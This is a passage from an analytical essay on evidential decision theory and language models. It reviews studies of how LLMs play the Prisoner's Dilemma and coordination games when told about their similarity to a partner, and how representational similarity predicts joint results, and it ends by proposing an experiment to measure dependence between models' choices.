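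The usual reply is that an agent makes all these guesses using the same general methods for predicting other systems. While it is still deliberating, it doesn't know which of its two estimates it will be able to check, and feedback on the ones it does check improves the methods behind both. If a small set of methods predicts most systems well, capable agents may all find it, and their estimates of dependence would agree for practical purposes. This is much the same assumption as the one behind convergent representations. It seems plausible for simple cases, such as a partner with identical code, but less so for complicated ones, because the number of hypothetical questions about complex agents may grow faster than the number of observations that bear on them.

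Agents could also test the neglected estimate by occasionally cooperating at random. This gives something up each time, and an occasional random defection could upset an arrangement that was working. It is also an odd test of the right quantity, because a random move, like the coin flip of Hofstadter's friend, doesn't come from the agent's reasoning. Agents that can communicate would do better to compare their prediction methods on questions whose answers they can check, then rely on the more successful one. They must then trust that success on those questions carries over to predicting each other's choices.

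### What nine language models did with a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, tests how language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar their opponent's decision-making is to their own. The game has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the stated similarity ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt defined this as similarity in how the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It also stated that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent could see the same information. Kundu and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

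| Models | Response as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reach between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperation peaks at 70% of runs when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o, an older model | mixes both moves at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

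The models' written reasoning suggests why they differ. At a score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini accepted that both players would reason alike, and concluded that both would notice that defecting has the higher payoff against either move and so would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100%. At 80%, one of its runs argued that both players would see that defection dominates, while another calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. In all these runs the model treats the two choices as linked, but the runs differ in whether it uses the link to choose its own move or only to predict.

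Kundu and colleagues capture the first use of the link in a definition. Everyone in a symmetric game plays the same strategy $s$, and a player considers switching to $s'$. The player supposes that each other player would switch with it with probability $b$ and otherwise stay put. For two players, with $u(x,y)$ the payoff for playing $x$ against $y$, the strategy $s$ is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch pays:

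$$u(s,s)\;\ge\;u\big(s',\;b\,s'+(1-b)\,s\big)\quad\text{for every } s'$$

When $b$ is 0, nobody follows, and the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. When $b$ is 1, everyone follows, and the only equilibria are the best outcomes the players can reach by all doing the same thing.

In their dilemma, a player that leaves mutual defection gets 2 with probability $b$ and 0 otherwise, compared with 1 for staying, so switching is better if $b$ is above one half. A player that leaves mutual cooperation expects $b + 3(1-b) = 3-2b$, compared with 2 for staying, so switching is better only if $b$ is below one half. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when $b$ is above one half, and mutual defection is the only one when $b$ is below it.

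The threshold is the same as the one for dependence because $b$ is a dependence. Suppose the partner follows the agent with probability $b$ and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability $p$. Then $q_C = b+(1-b)p$ and $q_D=(1-b)p$, and the difference is $b$ whatever $p$ is. Gemini made essentially this calculation at a score of 60%. But a 60% similarity score could instead mean that the partner makes the same choice as the agent 60% of the time and the opposite choice 40% of the time. The dependence is then only 0.2, and the score would have to exceed 75% for cooperation to be the better choice. In steps of ten percentage points, the lowest score at which cooperation is clearly better is 60% on the first reading and 80% on the second. These scores would fit the range in which the six models came to cooperate every time. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models usually adopted the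 first reading.

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that under the definition, a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation has no reason to cooperate at any $b$.

Changing the payoffs gives better evidence that some models were calculating. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at one half, and the models behaved much as before. When Kundu and colleagues instead raised what a player gains from the other's cooperation, so that the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10, the threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Giving Gemini more room to reason also made its switch to cooperation sharper and moved it closer to what the definition predicts. For this model at least, deliberation led to more consistent use of the supposed tie.

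Other variations fit the definition less well. In a game with three players who could each contribute to a common pool, the threshold is again one half, yet DeepSeek and Gemma contributed in at most 42% of runs at any score, and Claude Haiku never contributed. When the prompt was reworded to give the same information as the percentage by which the players were "different", Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When the similarity was 0%, Gemma always drove straight, which makes sense if zero similarity means that the other driver will do the opposite, but risks a crash if it means that the choices are independent.

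### Scores that measure nothing

In a second set of experiments, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as questions about decision theory or behaviour in the same game. Others were personality tests, moral dilemmas or expert-level examination questions. Two were random series of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. The source made little difference to most models. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the similarity was between two random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these sequences as noise, but they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of runs, respectively, when the sequences matched perfectly.

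A random score can make two models' choices match without giving either a reason to cooperate. Suppose both cooperate whenever they see a score of 80%. Across many pairs with different scores, the choices will be strongly correlated because both players in a pair respond to the same score. But a player that sees 80% and knows how its partner responds to it already expects cooperation, and would get a payoff of 3 by defecting. The score screens off each player's choice from the other's, as the type did in the first example. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by contrast, the signal changed when a player changed its policy, so its partner would have detected a plan to defect more.

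Models are also generous judges of their own resemblance to others. Kundu and colleagues computed similarity from how often two models gave the same answers, then separately had each model read another's answers and reasoning and rate the similarity itself. The rating model didn't see its own answers to those questions. The pairs then played the dilemma with one kind of score or the other. With these payoffs, a pair's average payoff is always 1 plus the share of moves that are cooperative, so the published payoffs imply the following cooperation rates:

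| Questions used for the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 43% | 55% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Expert examination | 2% | 62% |

On the examination questions, the models often gave different answers, and they almost always defected when they saw a score that reflected this. When they instead rated each other's reasoning, they judged themselves alike and mostly cooperated. Reasoning written in the same careful style can look alike and still reach different conclusions, and the outcome of a dilemma depends on the conclusions. A model that relied on its own impression of similarity could therefore be exploited by any partner that wrote as it did. GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, would be such a partner if it kept defecting as it did in the first experiment.

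### Identity, attitudes and shared histories

Models often behave differently when they learn that they are playing a copy of themselves, which could be a kind of loyalty or an inference about what the copy will do. Cuhel, Za and Panos separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They were responding to the expected connection between choices rather than to shared identity, as evidential reasoning requires. The study is also evidence against the idea that reason alone will supply that connection, because identical instructions to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions.

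There is some sign that models are converging in how they think about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable language models tended to view EDT more favourably. They trace the finding back to 2025 work by Oesterheld and others, who had written a set of questions about these problems. If the trend continues, it would be convergence in decision procedures themselves, which similarity scores on encyclopedia passages can't reveal. But a model may not act on the attitude it expresses when answering a question. Two models that favour EDT also need to believe that their choices are connected before either has reason to cooperate.

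Outside experiments, agents aren't given a trustworthy similarity score, so they would have to judge similarity from behaviour. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on large pretrained models do this when they plan ahead, and consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The explanation extends the 2025 work on embedded agents. An agent that is unsure which decision algorithm it is running can treat its own deliberation as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly. Kundu and colleagues add that the agents saw either a full record of their past dealings with each other or records of how each had played against the same third parties. The agents therefore had more information than a single score, and could form a detailed picture of their partner.

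A detailed record can weaken the dependence as well as strengthen it. If it suggests that the partner runs the same algorithm, the agent has more reason to treat its own decision as evidence of the partner's. If it only shows how often agents of this type cooperate, it weakens the dependence, as the tickle does. In the example of the 200 pairs, an agent that sees its partner cooperate once becomes 90% sure that both are the cooperative type, and the dependence drops from 0.64 to 0.39. After the agent sees a second cooperation, it drops to 0.08. An agent that still cooperates at that point must think that more than a shared tendency connects the two choices, or have another motive, such as returning a favour. Records of play against third parties separate these explanations better than records of direct dealings, because two agents that have never met have no favours to return.

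## What games between language models show

Most of the studies so far measured either what models represent or how they choose, but Potter and colleagues measured both in the same models. Their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct test of whether models with similar representations get better results when they interact.

### Representational similarity and success in games

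The 23 models came from eight families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Pairing each model with every other model and with itself gives 276 pairs. Potter and colleagues calculated CKA from the models' activations on ordinary text, separately from the games, so nothing that happened during play could affect the scores. Each pair then played four games, at least four times each:

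- *Word guessing.* One player picks a secret word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint. The other player sees the letter and the hint and guesses the word. The score is the number of correct guesses over 26 letters.
- *Public good.* Each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the players share it equally. The score is a player's money after five rounds.
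- *Divide a dollar.* Each player demands part of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The score is a player's total over five rounds.
- *Beauty contest.* Each player picks a number from 0 to 100. A player's score is 100 minus the distance between its number and two-thirds of the average of both numbers, added up over five rounds.

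A simple correlation between similarity and score would be misleading because each model appears in 23 pairs. A generous model whose representations happened to resemble everyone else's would give all 23 of its pairs both high similarity and high scores. Potter and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects regression:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the outcome when models $i$ and $j$ play, $\beta$ is the effect of similarity, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ adjust for traits that affect a model's games with every partner, such as skill or generosity, but they can't adjust for anything specific to a pair, such as training data that only those two models share.

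Similarity had a positive and statistically significant effect in all four games. The table shows the scores from the fitted lines at the lowest similarity in the sample (0.106) and the highest (0.92). The last column shows what each player would get if both played in the best way that treats them equally.

| Game | Least similar | Most similar | Increase | Best equal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
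| Word guessing | 9.0 | 14.8 | 66% | 26 |
| Public good | $154 | $197 | 27% | $371 |
| Divide a dollar | $1.52 | $1.87 | 24% | $2.50 |
| Beauty contest | 421 | 436 | 4% | 500 |

Potter and colleagues expected the beauty contest to show the weakest effect, because its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose 0. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, always chose 0 whatever its partner did.

The results held when Potter and colleagues calculated CKA on mathematics problems or on questions about common misconceptions. They also held with unbiased CKA, which corrects much of the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found in wide networks. In word guessing, for example, the slope was 7.16 with unbiased CKA and 7.23 with ordinary CKA. Chance similarity between wide layers is therefore unlikely to explain the finding.

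### Other explanations for the effect

Models with similar representations might do well together only because they make similar choices. To test this, Potter and colleagues added the gap between the two players' choices to the regression. In the public good game and divide a dollar, the effect of representational similarity hardly changed, and the gap had no significant effect of its own. In the beauty contest, the gap predicted the score and representational similarity no longer did.

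Differences in capability don't explain the effect either, except perhaps in the beauty contest. When Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the two models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, the effect remained clear in the other three games.

Potter and colleagues then combined the four games and controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family or shared a tokenizer, and for how much they differed in size. Similarity still had the largest effect. But the difference between the least and most similar pairs was only 0.06 standard deviations in the main experiment, compared with 0.34 when they reran the games with less randomness in the models' answers. This analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

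Potter and colleagues also divided each model's layers into thirds and found that similarity in the early layers had the strongest effect. They suggest that successful pairs share a basic understanding of words and their meanings. However, a slope measures the change in score per unit of CKA, so it also depends on how much CKA varies. If early layers differ less from pair to pair than late layers do, the same improvement in score produces a steeper slope. Dividing each slope by its standard error, which the published confidence intervals imply, avoids this problem:

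| Game | Slope: early, middle, late | Slope ÷ standard error: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 10.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 7.8, 7.9, 7.6 |
| Public good | 73.3, 32.8, 30.1 | 5.0, 4.3, 4.6 |
| Divide a dollar | 0.60, 0.29, 0.14 | 3.7, 3.8, 2.3 |
| Beauty contest | 21.8, 12.1, 14.2 | 2.4, 2.6, 3.4 |

The early layers have the steepest slopes, but they aren't clearly the best predictors in any game, so the result doesn't show which stage of processing matters. The stage is important because Usama and Chang found that models differ most in their later layers, closer to the answer. If only early layers predicted success, the result would mostly concern shared vocabulary.

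The same pairs also did four writing tasks. Each model brainstormed alone, read both sets of ideas, and then wrote its own piece. The fitted line predicts about 5.6 distinct ideas in ten haiku from the least similar pair and about 2.8 in ten from the most similar pair. In more similar pairs, the piece a model wrote after seeing its partner's ideas was also closer to what it wrote from its own ideas alone. This is probably because similar partners have similar ideas, which would support the inference from similar representations to similar outputs.

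### Why better results are not correlated choices

Doing well together is different from choosing alike. In divide a dollar, players who demand 40 and 60 cents share the whole dollar, but players who both demand 60 cents get nothing. In the public good game, two players that never contribute make identical choices and finish with $100 each. This distinction fits the test that controlled for the gap between choices, in which closer choices did not explain why similar pairs did better in these two games.

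In word guessing, the players have different tasks. When GPT-OSS-20B played itself, it chose "mystery", gave the hint "puzzle" and guessed correctly. When a Falcon model chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". Shared associations help the guesser predict what its partner meant, which is useful to an agent under any decision theory, including CDT.

Players can also influence each other directly. In every game except word guessing, each player sees the other's choice and reasoning after each round. In one public good game, Llama 3.3 70B contributed $50 and Gemma 3 12B contributed $20. After reading each other's explanations, Llama cut its contribution to $25 and Gemma raised its contribution to $45. In a beauty contest, Llama 3.2 11B first chose 50, while GPT-OSS-20B explained that rational players should choose 0. Llama chose 0 in the next round, apparently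 because GPT-OSS-20B had persuaded it. Models with similar representations might simply find each other's explanations easier to follow.

In the public good game, each dollar a player contributes returns 65 cents to that player and 65 cents to its partner. In a single round, a causal reasoner that cares only about its own money contributes nothing. An evidential reasoner with the same goal contributes if it expects each extra dollar it puts in to go with more than about 54 extra cents from its partner. Over five rounds, however, the causal reasoner may also contribute, to encourage its partner to do the same. Higher earnings therefore don't show whether either model treated its choice as evidence. First-round choices would be more informative because the players make them before any exchange, but Potter and colleagues analyse totals over all five rounds.

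The sample also includes 23 pairs of identical models, which share their goals and decision procedure as well as their representations, so their success could come from any of these. Controlling for identical pairs and for families helps, but two models from different families may still have had similar post-training. Potter and colleagues think that similarity probably reflects "deeper, unmeasured aspects of model design and training". These could include the differences in post-training that Affonso thinks explain why some companies' models cooperate much more than others. The lowest CKA in the sample is between two Gemma models from the same company, so a low score doesn't show that two models have different goals or procedures.

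Even a perfect version of this regression would not measure dependence. Suppose that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, members of similar pairs each cooperate 80% of the time and members of dissimilar pairs 40%, with all choices made independently. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, similar pairs average 1.8 per player and dissimilar pairs 1.4, so the regression would show a large effect. But for agents that know these rates, the dependence is zero, as it was for the earlier pair that each cooperated 90% of the time.

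### Agreement that survives incentives against it

A simpler experiment tests whether choices match when players cannot communicate. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of three conditions. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the coordination condition, a player earned a reward only if another player gave the same answer, and in the divergence condition, only if the other player gave a different one. The people could win a real dollar, while the models were only told in their prompts that they would receive a reward.

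The agreement rate is the chance that two independently drawn answers match:

| Players | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

In the picking arm, where players had no reason to match, even two different models agreed more than twice as often as two people. The studies of open-ended responses discussed earlier had no human baseline.

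Models answered differently when they had to match. Asked for a positive number, they chose 1 5.8% of the time in the picking arm and 78.8% of the time in the coordination arm. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point, meaning one that stands out as a natural choice for players trying to match. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, warns that coordination between people and models may fail if different answers stand out to each.

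Thinking doesn't always increase agreement, though. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time in the picking arm and only 79% of the time when they were supposed to match. Ballestero and colleagues also repeated the picking arm with the 14 models still available, this time instructing them to think thoroughly, and agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Thinking seems to make answers more varied when the copies aren't trying to match.

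The divergence arm is especially informative because agreement persists there even though both players are trying to avoid it. High agreement in the coordination arm could mean only that each player predicts the other well, which very different agents can do if an answer is obvious enough. The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the divergence task, since they mostly discussed choosing obscure answers. But two copies that reason the same way can both reject the obvious city and choose the same obscure one.

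Gemma 3 27B was the extreme case: its answers matched each other 93% of the time in the divergence arm, and it gave fewer than two different answers per question on average. Most models were better at diverging, and DeepSeek-R1's answers matched each other only 11% of the time.

The models could have avoided matching answers more often. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the divergence arm. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, also reduced agreement, although people still agreed less often. Without any randomness, two copies with the same prompt always give the same answer, even when instructed to differ.

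Telling models that they were playing an identical copy made little difference to how often they agreed. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the coordination arm and fell by 2.0 points in the divergence arm. The information did change what the models wrote; in the divergence arm, for example, they discussed randomising more often. Models can evidently reason about being copies without changing their choices much. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by contrast, stated similarity scores had a large effect on most models.

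Agreement between different models, the figure most relevant to separately trained networks, dropped from 36% to 8% once the models had a reason to differ. That is still twice the human rate, but most of the agreement that remains between copies of the same model seems to depend on their shared weights. Pairs that agreed more in the picking arm also tended to agree more in the other two arms, so some of the original similarity persists.

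As with the shared tendencies discussed earlier, a model's answer is evidence about its copy's answer only while the model is unsure of its own tendencies. Suppose a model must name a letter and knows that copies agree 27% of the time, but not which letters it favours. If it chooses Q, it should think there is a 27% chance that its copy chose Q too, compared with about 3% if it chooses another letter. The dependence for Q is the difference between these, 0.24.

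These games also lack the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players want to match or both want to differ, and neither can gain at the other's expense. Ballestero and colleagues did not measure representations, so their results can't show whether the pairs that keep agreeing are the ones with similar representations.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of both studies. Pairs of models would play one-shot dilemmas without communicating, and researchers would vary their representations separately from their goals and decision procedures. This requires at least three kinds of pair:

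| Pair | Representations | Goals and decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | similar | same |
| First comparison | dissimilar | same |
| Second comparison | similar | different |

If similar representations link agents' choices, dependence should fall in the first comparison and stay high in the second. If a shared decision procedure links them, the results should be reversed. Dependence might also fall in both comparisons, which would suggest that choices are linked only when agents share both similar representations and a decision procedure.

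For the first comparison, researchers could train small language models on texts that overlap to different degrees, then give them all the same post-training. The same post-training can still produce different values in models trained on different texts, so the researchers would need to check that the models in each pair had the same goals and decision procedures. They could test goals with choices that affect only how much each player receives, and decision procedures with Newcomb-like problems. Only pairs that matched on both tests would play the dilemmas.

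The second comparison could start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy to reason causally and the other evidentially, or train one to care more about its partner's payoff. *PRISM* found very small changes in CKA after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the copies' representations could remain similar. Researchers should change goals in one pair of copies and procedures in another, because the otter and orchid agents described earlier show that goals and procedures can affect dependence differently.

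Repeating a single prompt would not reveal any dependence between two models' choices, because even identical models sample their answers independently. The experiment therefore needs many versions of the dilemma with the same payoffs but a different story, wording or order of options. Researchers can then check whether the versions that lead one model to cooperate also lead the other to cooperate.

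For example, suppose each model cooperates in 60 of 100 versions:

| Versions where both cooperate | Second cooperates when first cooperates | Second cooperates when first defects | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 48 | 80% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

All three pairs have the same cooperation rates, but only the last pair has enough dependence between the players' choices to exceed the threshold at which cooperation is justified for an evidential reasoner in the standard dilemma. The middle pair is exactly at that threshold.

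Researchers would also have to decide what the players know. Let $k$ stand for everything that both players know before they start to reason, such as the payoffs, their partner's type and how often each usually cooperates. Writing $C$ for cooperation and $D$ for defection, the outcome to measure is

$$d=\sum_k P(k)\big[P(C_2\mid C_1,k)-P(C_2\mid D_1,k)\big]$$

Without this adjustment, two models could appear linked simply because the gains are visible to both in advance and both cooperate more when the gains are larger. Including a model's usual cooperation rate in $k$ screens off the correlation that comes from a known tendency, so any remaining dependence comes from how the models reason about the particular version.

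Standard payoffs would make this hard to measure, because most current models defect almost every time in the one-shot game. If the first model never cooperates, researchers can't estimate what the second does when the first cooperates. They could raise the gains from mutual cooperation or train models to cooperate in some games and defect in others.

The researchers should also measure representational similarity while the models are reasoning about the dilemmas. Training a copy to follow a different decision procedure might barely change how it represents encyclopedia passages but change how it represents the other player's choice. The second comparison would then not have kept the representations relevant to the decision fixed. It may be impossible to separate representations from decision procedures completely, because the part of a network that represents what follows from an action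 may also be part of how it decides.
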